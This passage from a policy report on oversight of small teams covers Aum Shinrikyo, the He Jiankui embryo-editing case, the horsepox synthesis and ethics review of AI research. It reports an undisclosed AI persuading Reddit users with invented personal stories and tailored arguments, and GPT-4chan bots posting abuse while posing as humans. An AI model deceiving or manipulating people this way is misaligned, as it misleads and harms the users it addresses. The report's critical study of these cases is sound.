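4. Human motives vary so much that a few people would cause the destruction even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom concludes that devastation would then be extremely likely unless states became far better at policing and cooperation, or motives changed. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or something equally bad.

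The more damage a technology can do in one use, the harder it can be to build and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year. Terrorism would become more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

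He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The premise that mass destruction will become so easy is the weakest, because nobody knows what remains to be invented. The trial by Hong and colleagues is somewhat reassuring, but only about AI models from mid-2025.

Bostrom thinks targeted controls can give partial protection. For example, governments could require licences for amateur biology and leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. He argues that protection against every possible black ball of this kind would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, but he leaves open whether such surveillance would be justified. A control on small AI teams can be worthwhile even if it falls far short of full protection, because it may prevent harms that kill dozens or thousands of people.

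### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo is evidence that some people would use such a technology. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the group should hasten the apocalypse. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) studies the group's weapons programmes with the help of former insiders. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, reports that the group had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Police estimated its wealth at ¥100 billion, according to the Cult Education Institute's *25 years after Tokyo subway attack*. Aum was much larger and richer than a small team, but only about a dozen members personally carried out its crimes.

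Aum tried to spread biological agents in 1990 and 1993 but apparently harmed nobody. The head of its biological programme had studied virology at doctoral level but lacked practical experience with bacteria. Bleek thinks Aum's bungling contributed as much to these failures as the difficulty of the task, so a more competent group might do better.

Aum had more success with chemistry. In 1995, it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing twelve people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Sakurai's *The Risk of Religious Freedom* (2006). Danzig explains in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that growing bacteria requires a "hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Lack of skill therefore blocked Aum's biological weapons but not its chemical ones. Aum also kept trying after each failure, so counting teams can understate the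 danger. Even if it learns nothing between attempts, a team with a 1% chance of success per attempt has almost a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

The authorities had several chances to discover what Aum was doing. Aum had gained legal status as a religious corporation in 1989, and police were reluctant to investigate a religion despite repeated complaints. When neighbours complained about a foul smell during one of the 1993 attempts, police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. *The Dissolution of Aum Shinri Kyô as a Religious Corporation* describes how the courts dissolved the corporation and liquidated its assets, which happened only after people had died.

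Even so, ordinary law enforcement had some effect. Aum avoided legitimate suppliers of microbes, presumably because investigators could have traced its purchases. In 1990, police arrested three of its leaders for fraud in a land purchase, without knowing that the group was building a chemical weapons plant on the site. Aum expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. No one used the delay to find out what it had been building, and in 1992 Aum resumed its biological programme.

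## Ethics review in biology and the He Jiankui case

Aum Shinrikyo grew bacteria without asking anyone's permission, but biologists at universities and hospitals usually need approval from a committee. These committees are the most familiar model for reviewing risky research, and two cases from 2018 test how well they work on small teams. According to the court that convicted He Jiankui, his team in China produced gene-edited babies without any genuine approval. A Canadian team that re-created an extinct virus obtained every approval it needed, but its work still alarmed biosecurity experts.

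### How a committee binds a biologist

Before experimenting on people, a researcher sends the institution's ethics committee a plan describing the procedure, the risks and how volunteers will consent. *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021), a study of the ethics of the He Jiankui case, lists three duties in such research: obtaining informed consent, avoiding risks that the expected benefits do not justify, and guarding against conflicts of interest.

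The committee relies on the employer and the funder to enforce its decisions. It also relies on the researcher's honesty, because it normally knows only what is in the application.

Research that involves human subjects, public money, genetic engineering or listed organisms can trigger a review or a legal restriction. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) explains that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, requires institutions to set up biosafety committees for genetic engineering. These committees oversee laboratory safety. NIH enforces the requirement mainly through its grants, so a company that takes no NIH money can usually ignore it.

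Rules on listed organisms can cover more people because they apply to anyone who has the organism. For example, possessing the smallpox virus is a crime in Canada, according to *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (Noyce and Evans, 2018).

The source of funding matters particularly in embryo research. Zou and colleagues explain that US law forbids federal spending on research that creates or destroys human embryos, but scientists in some states can edit embryos in a laboratory with private money. A clinical trial that placed those embryos in a woman's uterus would need permission from the Food and Drug Administration, whoever paid for it. In the United Kingdom, a single regulator issues permits for embryo research, so a scientist cannot avoid the regulator by changing funders.

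A private team can therefore fall outside review altogether if it belongs to no institution, takes no public money, tests nothing on people and holds no listed organism. Even a team that must answer to a committee may find the committee easy to satisfy. Chen and colleagues cite research that found some Chinese committees lacked experience, came under pressure from the authorities or existed only as a formality. Zou and colleagues cite a specialist who says members often hold other posts in the same institution and have no relevant training.

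### The experiment in Shenzhen

Dr He was a biophysicist with no medical licence. After a doctorate at Rice University and a research post at Stanford, he joined the Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) in Shenzhen in 2012. He also founded Direct Genomics, which developed DNA-sequencing machines. *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019), an investigation for the journal *Science*, reports that a city programme to attract researchers gave Dr He about $6 million to start up.

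According to investigators from Guangdong province, Dr He began secretly assembling a team in June 2016. He planned to edit human embryos to disable the CCR5 gene. HIV uses the protein made by this gene to infect immune cells, so a child without a working copy of the gene would be resistant to most HIV infections. The child could also pass the change on to later generations.

It is still unclear exactly who paid for the experiment. The investigators said that Dr He had raised the money himself, and he had many possible sources. Chen and colleagues report that he owned or had a large stake in at least seven companies. *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment* notes that important details of his links to companies, and of his support from political and scientific institutions, have never been made public.

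On 7 March 2017, He Jiankui applied for approval to the ethics committee of HarMoniCare, a Shenzhen hospital. The application has seven signatures. The committee's chair was an administrator at the hospital and had once been a director of Direct Genomics. After the scandal broke, the hospital said that the committee had never met to discuss the experiment and that it suspected the signatures were forged. The provincial investigators and the court both concluded that the approval was a forgery, though Cohen, writing before the trial, pointed out that the investigators had released no proof. Either a former business associate of Dr He chaired the review or, if the signatures were forged, no committee examined the plan.

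Dr He began recruiting that month through an AIDS support group in Beijing. Eight couples joined, each with an HIV-positive man and an HIV-negative woman. *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* values the fertility treatment, care and allowances he offered at $40,000, and suggests that this may have affected the couples' judgement. They also had few alternatives, because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment. To get around those rules, the team had other people take the couples' blood tests.

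The first two couples came to SUSTech on 10 June 2017 for a 50-minute meeting about the experiment. The consent form called the experiment research on an AIDS vaccine. Chen and colleagues found that the form did not properly explain what might happen if the editing changed the wrong part of the genome. The couples also do not seem to have learned that "washing" the father's sperm, which the team did anyway, prevents him from passing HIV to the child. A competent committee could have refused the experiment solely because it exposed the children to the risks of editing they did not need.

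SUSTech later said that the work had taken place off campus without its knowledge, and that Dr He had been on unpaid leave since February 2018. However, the consent meeting was held at the university eight months before his leave began.

Dr He needed doctors to carry out the fertility treatment. According to the court, the team misled doctors into implanting embryos in two women without knowing the embryos had been edited. The provincial investigators gave a somewhat different account, in which he directed some practitioners to edit the embryos as well as implant them. HarMoniCare denied taking part in any of the treatment.

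After a failed first attempt, one woman received two edited embryos in late March or early April 2018, according to a book extract on Stanford Law School's website. She gave birth to twin girls in October. Neither girl had the exact change that Dr He wanted to copy from people with natural resistance, and one still had a working copy of the gene. Chen and colleagues also report unintended changes elsewhere in the girls' genomes.

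Dr He had planned to announce the births alongside a scientific paper, a month or two after a summit on genome editing in Hong Kong. But on 8 November he entered the experiment in a public register of clinical trials, where Antonio Regalado, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review*, found it. Regalado published his story on 25 November. The Associated Press then reported the births, and Dr He released videos defending the work. On 28 November, he told the summit that a second woman was pregnant with an edited embryo. Her baby, the third edited child, was born in 2019.

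Chinese authorities suspended his research the day after his talk, and SUSTech dismissed him in January 2019. On 30 December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan (about $430,000). *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* reports that one colleague received two years and a fine of 1 million yuan. The other received 18 months, with two years' probation, and a fine of 500,000 yuan.

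All three had pleaded guilty to practising medicine illegally. China's criminal law at the time did not mention editing embryos, so the case depended on their lack of medical licences. *Human genome editing* (Townsend, 2020) suggests that the same work might have been permitted, or at least unregulated, if they had been licensed doctors.

### The people who knew

Ryan Ferrell, Dr He's publicist, counted about 60 people outside the project who knew or suspected what Dr He was doing before the news broke. Cohen traced several of them, and the table summarises what he found.

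| Person | What he knew | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen Quake, Dr He's former supervisor at Stanford | The plan at an early stage, and the pregnancy in April 2018 | Says he advised against it, then urged Dr He to follow the proper ethical process; congratulated him on the pregnancy |
| Bill Efcavitch, adviser to Direct Genomics | The plan at an early stage, and the pregnancy in April 2018 | Warned him about the risk to his career and privately hoped the experiment would fail |
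| Steve Lombardi, business consultant | Dr He's ambition to edit embryos, from August 2017 | Told him to deal with the ethics, and approached possible investors |
| William Hurlbut, bioethicist at Stanford | That Dr He wanted to do the experiment, but not that it had begun | Tried to dissuade him |
| Matthew Porteus, children's cancer specialist at Stanford | The plan and the supposed ethics approval, from January 2018 | Criticised him for at least half an hour and assumed he would stop |
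| Craig Mello, Nobel laureate and adviser to Direct Genomics | The pregnancy | Objected that it met no medical need, and asked not to hear any more |
| Michael Deem, Dr He's doctoral supervisor at Rice | Attended the consent meeting in June 2017 | Told the Associated Press that he thought the volunteers understood the risks |

Some of these accounts are disputed or incomplete. Deem's lawyers later said he had not met the parents of the edited children. Yu Jun, a prominent Chinese geneticist, also attended the consent meeting. He told Cohen he had been chatting about something else and did not know Dr He intended to implant edited embryos. Stanford investigated Quake, Hurlbut and Porteus and cleared all three, but did not publish the details.

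None of the 60 warned the public or the wider scientific community. Some thought private criticism was enough. Porteus believed he had talked Dr He out of it, while Hurlbut hoped that a friendly relationship would let him slow Dr He down. Neither knew the experiment was already well under way. Others learned of it only after the woman was pregnant. Ferrell had misgivings, but reasoned that the story would be enormous whatever he did, and moved to Shenzhen to work for Dr He.

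Chen and colleagues suggest further reasons. Scientists who exposed a colleague risked being seen as troublemakers and might have found it harder to collaborate with others. Scientists also usually treat letters from colleagues as confidential. Most of Dr He's confidants lived outside China, may not have known its rules, and had no obvious authority to contact.

The scientific community's position was not entirely clear either. In early 2017, a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, had concluded that trials of this kind "might be permitted" under strict conditions. Dr He told Alta Charo, a committee member, that he had met all the conditions. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biology and William Hurlbut's son, thinks the committee should have drawn a clearer line. Its members reply that Dr He ignored their conditions, and Charo doubts that a recommendation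 to ban the work would have stopped him.

Chen and colleagues argue that the confidants had a professional duty to speak out, even if doing so did them some harm. They think those who stayed silent share a small part of the blame, since the experiment ended as soon as it became public. They support an international body to which scientists could report such work. This would give scientists someone to tell, but it would not remove their fear of losing colleagues' trust.

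The silence is surprising because one person could have ended the secrecy. If each of the 60 had independently had a 5% chance of speaking out, there would have been about a 95% chance that at least one did. But their decisions were not independent, because they had similar reasons to stay silent and many belonged to the same professional circles. A regulator should therefore be wary of assuming that a secret will come out because many people know it.

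### How the controls failed

China's rules clearly covered Dr He's work. Under guidelines from 2003, nobody was supposed to implant a genetically modified embryo, and regulations from 2016 required ethics review for research on people. But the penalties were weak. Chen and colleagues describe the 2003 guidelines as non-binding, and Zou and colleagues note that breaking them did not lead to any specific charge or sentence.

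The authorities apparently did not know about the work, although dozens of private individuals did. George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, finds this hard to believe because China watches its citizens closely and Dr He made little effort to hide, but Church cited no direct evidence. Dr He's public statements would have misled anyone who relied on them. In January 2017, he told a meeting in California that creating gene-edited people before resolving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". That July, he urged other researchers to be cautious without mentioning that he had already begun recruiting couples. He entered the experiment in the public register only after the twins were born.

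He Jiankui needed fertility doctors and a hospital's approval, so he depended on gatekeepers. If the approval was forged, as HarMoniCare says, a doctor could have discovered this by calling the hospital. Gatekeepers therefore protect people only if they check what they are given.

He Jiankui was punished more than 14 months after the twins were born. Exposure came sooner and ended the experiment within days, but a second woman was already pregnant. If one of his confidants had gone public in January 2018, there might have been no edited children.

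### Whether the punishment deterred others

A more favourable reading is that the system failed once and then worked, because exposure may have prevented many more births. Dr He had ambitions well beyond one experiment. In 2017, he asked Lombardi to look for investors in a business offering "genetic medical tourism" from China or Thailand. In 2018, he discussed opening a clinic with John Zhang, who runs a fertility centre in New York. Zhang told Cohen that he had nothing to do with the edited babies and that any collaboration was now over.

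Dr He's prison sentence may also have made other scientists more careful. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, proposed editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness. Zou and colleagues report that he has not done so because the Russian authorities have not approved it. This is some evidence that a refusal can stop a scientist who wants to work openly, but it does not show that Dr He's sentence deterred Rebrikov.

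The absence of known imitators is weaker evidence. Dr He's project stayed hidden for more than two years, and a more secretive team might stay hidden longer. Few people have both the skill and the wish to repeat the experiment, so there might have been no imitators even without the prison sentence. Scientists have also called for a moratorium, and some companies now pursue embryo editing openly, so fear of punishment is only one of several influences on whether others try it.

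Deterrence also depends on what the person wants. Dr He wanted recognition, which he could get only by revealing his work, and anyone with the same motive now knows that revealing such work may lead to prison. Chen and colleagues suggest he may have expected praise, and the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, briefly celebrated the births as a historic breakthrough before deleting the article. A team that wants to do harm, or to sell a product without explaining how it works, has less need to reveal its work.

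China has since made the law much clearer. In 2020, it added an article on research involving human genes and embryos to its Civil Code and made implanting edited embryos a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. It set up a national committee on the ethics of science and technology, which also covers AI, and widened the scope of ethics review in 2023. Under guidelines from July 2024, no clinical research on heritable editing is currently permissible. Zou and colleagues welcome these changes but warn that several agencies' responsibilities still overlap, which may leave none clearly in charge.

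Clearer law will help little if review remains weak in practice. In July 2026, *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* (McCarthy, 2026) reported that a medical university in Shanghai was investigating a young girl's death in an experiment led by a prominent scientist at its hospital. CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* reports that the treatment was for a non-life-threatening condition. The experiment treated a living child and did not involve embryos, so it does not show that anyone has copied Dr He, but it does raise doubts about how well Chinese institutions supervise their best-known researchers.

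Dr He left prison in April 2022 and soon returned to research. Vesti.bg's *Китайският д-р Франкенщайн* summarises an interview he gave to *The New York Times* in January 2026. He was living at a government-backed research centre near Beijing, where a sponsor he would not name provided his apartment and a bodyguard. The authorities had taken his passport. He said that he was working on treatments for Alzheimer's disease and a severe muscle disease, that he experimented only on mice, and that a state-funded medical academy in Shenzhen had offered him a job.

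He Jiankui did not apologise for the 2018 experiment and said that people had not been ready for it. Holod's *Китайский «доктор Франкенштейн» назвал лидера в области генной инженерии* (2026) adds that he saw new Chinese rules on biomedical research as a sign that the country was opening up to such work. The rules forbid changing the DNA of human reproductive cells, but journalists noted that they leave some room for research. His career could either deter or encourage other scientists. He spent three years in prison and lost his freedom to travel, but he still has a laboratory, a wealthy backer and prospects of a state-funded post.

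### The horsepox virus

In January 2018, Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans published a paper on how they had re-created horsepox, a virus that scientists believed to be extinct, from synthetic DNA. Noyce and Evans, of the University of Alberta in Canada, carried out the experiments. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that hoped to turn the virus into a safer smallpox vaccine, funded the work. According to a headline in *Science*, it cost $100,000, which is well within the budget of a small team.

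Inglesby (2018) explains in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* that horsepox does not infect people but is closely related to the virus that causes smallpox. Smallpox no longer exists in nature, and the only known stocks are in two secure laboratories in Russia and the United States. Noyce and Evans acknowledge that any method for making horsepox could also be used to make smallpox. Securing these stocks offers less protection if someone can build the virus from scratch.

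People disagree about how difficult that would be. Advisers to the World Health Organization (WHO), who heard about the horsepox work in November 2016, noted that it had not required exceptional skill or much money or time. Noyce and Evans say the work requires advanced training, inside knowledge and facilities that few people have. Both may be right, because a task that is fairly routine for an experienced virologist can be impossible for a beginner.

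The team did not try to avoid review. Noyce and Evans say that they obtained all the approvals their institution required, told WHO about their research interests and commissioned a legal review. At their request, four Canadian federal agencies also evaluated the paper before publication, and the team used their comments to prepare the final version.

These checks were well suited to finding out whether the work was legal and the laboratory safe. An escaped horsepox virus would have posed little danger to people, so a committee concerned with laboratory accidents had no strong reason to refuse. The greater danger was that someone else might use the published knowledge to make smallpox. The federal agencies may have considered this, but they saw the paper after the virus existed, and only because the researchers chose to ask them. Noyce and Evans do not describe any reviewer who had to decide,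 before the work began, whether its benefits justified that danger.

In the journal editorial *Re-creation of Horsepox Virus*, Imperiale (2018) describes a choice between the benefit of a new smallpox vaccine and the risk that someone could release smallpox on a largely unvaccinated population. In *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, Koblentz (2018) thinks the benefit was small because he found little scientific support for a horsepox vaccine and an even weaker business case. Inglesby also concludes that the benefits did not justify the risks, and calls for stronger oversight of any research that could make a pandemic more likely.

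Noyce and Evans reply that talented scientists could already have worked out the method from earlier publications, so their paper added little danger. They argue that the same techniques could lead to new vaccines and cancer treatments. In their view, attempts to hold back a technology always fail eventually, and governments should control its dangerous products instead. Canada already does this by making it a crime to possess smallpox. But that approach depends on catching people before they release the virus, and a ban on possession may not deter someone willing to cause an epidemic.

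Better enforcement would have helped in Dr He's case. If the fertility doctors had checked his approval with the hospital, or his confidants had known whom to call, someone might have stopped him in time. The same measures would have made no difference to the horsepox team, whose approvals were real. A reviewer could have stopped that project only with the authority to refuse it because of what others might do with the results.

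Such a reviewer would also have to predict those consequences. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* (DiEuliis and Gronvall, 2018) uses the horsepox controversy to examine how hard it is to forecast the risks and benefits of a discovery. A reviewer might be too cautious and block a useful vaccine because of a danger that never materialises, or too permissive and approve a paper that turns out to be useful only to a terrorist.

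## Ethics review of AI work

No one was clearly responsible for asking what strangers might do with the horsepox team's results. The US federal rules on human subjects exclude that question from ethics review, since a board weighing a study's risks should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. This makes sense for protecting volunteers in a medical trial, but the main danger of an AI model often begins after the research ends, when other people start using it.

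### Why most model building needs no approval

Under the US rules, a human subject is a living person whom a researcher studies by interacting or intervening with them, or by using their identifiable private information. Training a model on public web pages usually involves neither. Fine-tuning a model to break into computer networks may involve no personal information at all. A board could correctly reply that such a proposal was not human-subjects research and return it without review.

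Ethics review can apply when researchers test a model on people, because the research then has human subjects, as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues clearly did. A university might therefore have to review a harmless survey of chatbot users but not the construction of the chatbot.

Private companies often fall outside the rules even when they experiment on people. In 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 users saw in their news feeds to test whether it affected their mood. Cornell University, whose researchers helped with the resulting paper, decided that its ethics programme did not cover the project because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The journal that published the paper noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules.

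The same is generally true of a start-up with private investors, a group of volunteers who meet online, or someone working alone and living on savings. Some companies have voluntarily set up internal ethics boards, but the managers who create such a board can overrule it.

### The Linux kernel experiment

One of the best-known failures of ethics review in computing involved the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Anyone can propose a change to the kernel, called a patch, and a community of maintainers decides whether to accept it. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed patches to see whether the maintainers would notice. According to HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum*, they used false identities and did not ask the maintainers to take part.

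The researchers did not consult the university's ethics board before the experiment. They explained in December 2020 that they had not thought of the project as human research, because they were studying the patching process and not individual people. The board later agreed and gave them a letter of exemption. Its review therefore had no effect on the experiment, and might have had none even if they had applied on time.

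It was Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer, who imposed sanctions, banning contributions from the whole University of Minnesota in April 2021. Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University* explains that the immediate cause was a separate Minnesota project whose patches had also aroused suspicion. The researchers apologised on 24 April and withdrew their paper from IEEE S&P (2021), a leading computer security conference that had accepted it. Their department apologised for the "inappropriately designed" project in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021).

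Kernel developers then had to check the university's earlier contributions, which included nearly 400 bug fixes since 2018. They found that none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. The Linux advisory board also proposed a good-practice guide for researchers, as LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* describes.

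The ban worked because it punished an institution. It stopped staff and students who had done nothing wrong from contributing, so the university had a strong reason to put things right. Banning a small unaffiliated team would not put pressure on any institution, and the team's members could return under new names.

### The Reddit experiment

The University of Zurich's committee had a much better opportunity to intervene. Researchers at the university wanted to know how persuasive AI could be on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and mark any reply that changes their mind.

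Ho (2025) reports in *The Washington Post* that the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the project in 2024. The Reddit experiment was one of the project's four studies. The committee told the researchers that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes. But a university spokesperson said that the committee's decisions were "not legally binding", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

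The researchers went ahead without telling the forum's users. They randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply. Some replies used only the post. Others were tailored to the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the author's earlier posts. The rest came from a model fine-tuned on replies that had changed people's minds. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the researchers falsely told the AI in its instructions that the users had given informed consent.

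The AI posted 1,783 comments over four months. Its tailored replies had the highest success rate, at 18%, and The Decoder reports that users did not notice they were dealing with AI. Some replies included invented personal stories.

The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts and said it would take legal action. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but stood by its approval of the study, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers agreed not to publish their results. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the university also promised stricter reviews, with its committee consulting online communities beforehand.

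In this case, the committee knew about the work, could give its opinion before anyone was affected, and recognised that the experiment was problematic, but it had no power to enforce its recommendations. Even in a well-run university, this kind of review depends on researchers' willingness to take advice.

### GPT-4chan

In 2022, Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher who makes YouTube videos, carried out a cruder version of the same idea without involving a committee. He fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion weights, on more than three years of posts from a section of the website 4chan known for racism and extremism. He then let bots based on the model post there without disclosing that they were bots. They wrote more than 15,000 posts in a day.

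Kilcher announced the project in June 2022 and published the weights of his model, GPT-4chan. People downloaded it more than a thousand times before Hugging Face, the website hosting it, blocked access. Two Stanford professors, Percy Liang and Rob Reich, organised an open letter condemning the release, and hundreds of researchers signed it. Kilcher said nobody had shown that the model had done any harm. He faced no formal penalty because he had not broken the rules of any university or funder.

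Comparing Kilcher's bots with the Zurich study offers some support for ethics review. A Zurich researcher checked every AI comment for harmful content before posting it, while Kilcher's bots posted abuse freely. The ethics committee may not be the reason for this difference, because careful researchers might have checked the comments anyway. But a university researcher has to write down a plan and defend it to someone, which Kilcher never had to do.

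Neither experiment caused mass harm, but a small team could use the same freedom to build something more dangerous. Hugging Face was the only gatekeeper that acted against GPT-4chan, and by then other people already had copies.

### Conferences as reviewers

AI researchers usually want to present their work at conferences, so conference organisers have some influence over people whom no university supervises. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation based partly on 42 interviews with people in the field, Shevlane notes that authors can come from anywhere and need no university post.

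In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. It replaced the statement with a checklist the following year. Other conferences appointed ethics reviewers. At NAACL 2021, a language technology conference, ordinary reviewers could refer a paper to a 36-member ethics committee. The committee's two chairs made recommendations, and the programme chairs decided what to do.

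Reviewers referred about 150 papers for ethics review. The programme chairs accepted seven of them on condition that the authors made changes, and eventually rejected one of the seven. This suggests that ethics review rarely decided whether a paper appeared. It does not show that the committee approved of the rest, since the conference may have rejected many of them for scientific reasons.

In *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021), NAACL's programme chairs called ethics review highly valuable but very difficult to do well. They thought it should happen when researchers design a study, because the work is finished by the time a paper reaches a conference. IEEE S&P, for example, responded to the Minnesota case by announcing an ethics review board for its 2022 conference, which could reject a similar paper but could not undo the experiment behind it.

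A rejected author can also publish elsewhere. Shevlane writes that researchers often post their papers online while a conference is still reviewing them, which conferences generally tolerate, and that they share their code and models online too. He says AI systems spread around the world with a kind of "diplomatic immunity" because people treat them as scientific knowledge rather than as hazardous machines. A conference can withhold prestige, which matters a great deal to a doctoral student but very little to a company that sells software.

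### Stanford's condition on grants

*Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes how Stanford University moved the review earlier, to the grant application stage. A researcher who applies for a grant from a participating programme must also submit a short statement about the risks that the project poses to society and how the team will reduce them. A panel of academics from several disciplines reads the statement and may ask for changes. The programme withholds the money until the process is complete, which gives researchers a reason to take part.

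The panel fills the gap in the human-subjects rules by considering, before work begins, harm to people outside the study, including harm from misuse. In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The problems it raised most often were harm to minority groups, failure to include the people affected, misuse of the results, and unrepresentative data.

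In a survey, 58% of the researchers who responded said the review process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. The survey was small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 58% figure runs from 37% to 77%. It also relied on the researchers' own opinions and had no comparison group of projects without review. Some of the reported design changes might have been as minor as an extra paragraph about privacy. Still, the results are encouraging for a measure that requires so few resources.

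The system covers only people who want the funding. A team that pays for its own chips can ignore it, as can a Stanford researcher who finds another funder. Other organisations, such as cloud companies that give start-ups free computing time, could adopt the same approach, but this would put much less pressure on a team that could afford its own chips.

### China's rules

China has gone furthest towards making ethics review of AI compulsory. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), which took effect on 1 December 2023, cover research on people and animals, as well as other work that may pose ethical risks to health, the environment or public order. A project can therefore require approval even if it has no human subjects.

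Universities, companies and other organisations that work on AI must set up an ethics committee if their research involves ethically sensitive areas. The committee needs at least seven members, including some from outside the organisation. It normally has 30 days to decide on a project, and two-thirds of the members present must vote to approve it. The committee can later suspend or stop the project.

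In August 2025, the Chinese government published a draft of separate rules for AI, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025). The draft would have required a committee only in organisations with "the necessary prerequisites". The final version, published on 3 April 2026 and effective on issue, refers back to the 2023 rule instead. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which includes an unofficial translation, says that every organisation developing AI must now have a committee. The final text seems less strict, since it directs organisations without a committee to use an outside "service centre".

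A service centre is a specialist body that reviews projects for others under official supervision. The five-person company described earlier would probably need one if it operated in China, because it has fewer people than a seven-member committee. The rules also require people with no organisation to take their projects to a qualified service centre, so on paper someone in Kilcher's position would need approval.

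Three kinds of AI work need a second review by government-appointed experts:

- systems that combine humans and machines and have a significant effect on people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise society;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

Bots like those in the Reddit experiment could fall into the second category. The company's hacking model might fall into the third, since the Chinese word for "safety" also means "security". But the list does not mention cyberattacks, weapons or models that design biological sequences. The rules also require the applicant's organisation to request the second review, without explaining who should do so for an applicant who has no organisation. Officials can waive this review if another approval process already checks the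 project's ethics.

Another change from the draft is more worrying for the control of dangerous systems. The draft required applicants to assess the risks of "intended use, misuse, and abuse", but the final version mentions only the risks of the expected application. Applicants therefore no longer have to assess possible misuse, though a committee can still raise it when weighing risks against benefits.

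Enforcement is also uncertain. The 2023 measures say that people who forge an approval or work without one may face penalties, and the 2026 measures refer to China's laws on cybersecurity, data and scientific research for the details. Neither set of measures specifies a fine. According to Geopolitechs, companies must provide proof of ethics review when they register certain algorithms with the government. This gives a company that wants to offer a public service a strong reason to comply, but it has less effect on a team that uses its model privately or publishes the weights anonymously.

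China is still building its ethics review system. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported in May that a pilot would begin in selected provinces. In August, a vice-minister said that several cities were being organised to carry out reviews, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). That article gave no figures for projects reviewed or refused. It is too early to say whether small teams are applying.

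### Careless teams and absent ones

The best argument for ethics review is that many people have never thought about how their work could cause harm. At the drug-discovery company that listed toxic molecules, one question from outsiders changed how the researchers saw their work. The Stanford survey suggests that such questions often influence a project's design, and a well-meaning team can answer them in a few pages.

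Critics can reply that review reaches the wrong people. Most applicants are at universities and already have colleagues who might object to a bad idea. Someone who does not realise that a project is risky may also not realise that it needs approval, as happened in Minnesota. A malicious team will not apply, or will describe its project as something harmless.

Making review compulsory for everyone solves part of this problem, but it also delays work. Under China's rules, a project on the list could wait 30 days for the first decision and another 30 for the second, with extensions in complicated cases. The five-person company's fine-tuning takes only three weeks. A team in a hurry would be tempted to start without permission, particularly if it thought nobody would check. Compulsory review would also hold up many harmless projects.

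The two positions are compatible because they concern different teams. Review can improve the work of careless people who deal with a university, funder or conference, and a few questions about misuse may achieve most of that benefit without giving reviewers a veto. Review offers very little protection against a team that does not want advice. To stop such a team, a supplier of something it needs, such as chips or access to a hosted model, would have to refuse to supply it without proof of approval. China's 2026 measures place no such duty on the companies that rent out chips.

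## Licences and supplier checks in other hazardous fields

In the United States, a company that sells the most dangerous quantities of radioactive material must first confirm that the buyer's licence is genuine. Radioactive-material licences also apply to private companies regardless of who funds their work, so they avoid the main gap in ethics review. Government investigators have tested the system undercover three times, which provides unusually direct evidence of how well it stops a small group that lies.

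### Undercover tests of radioactive-material licences

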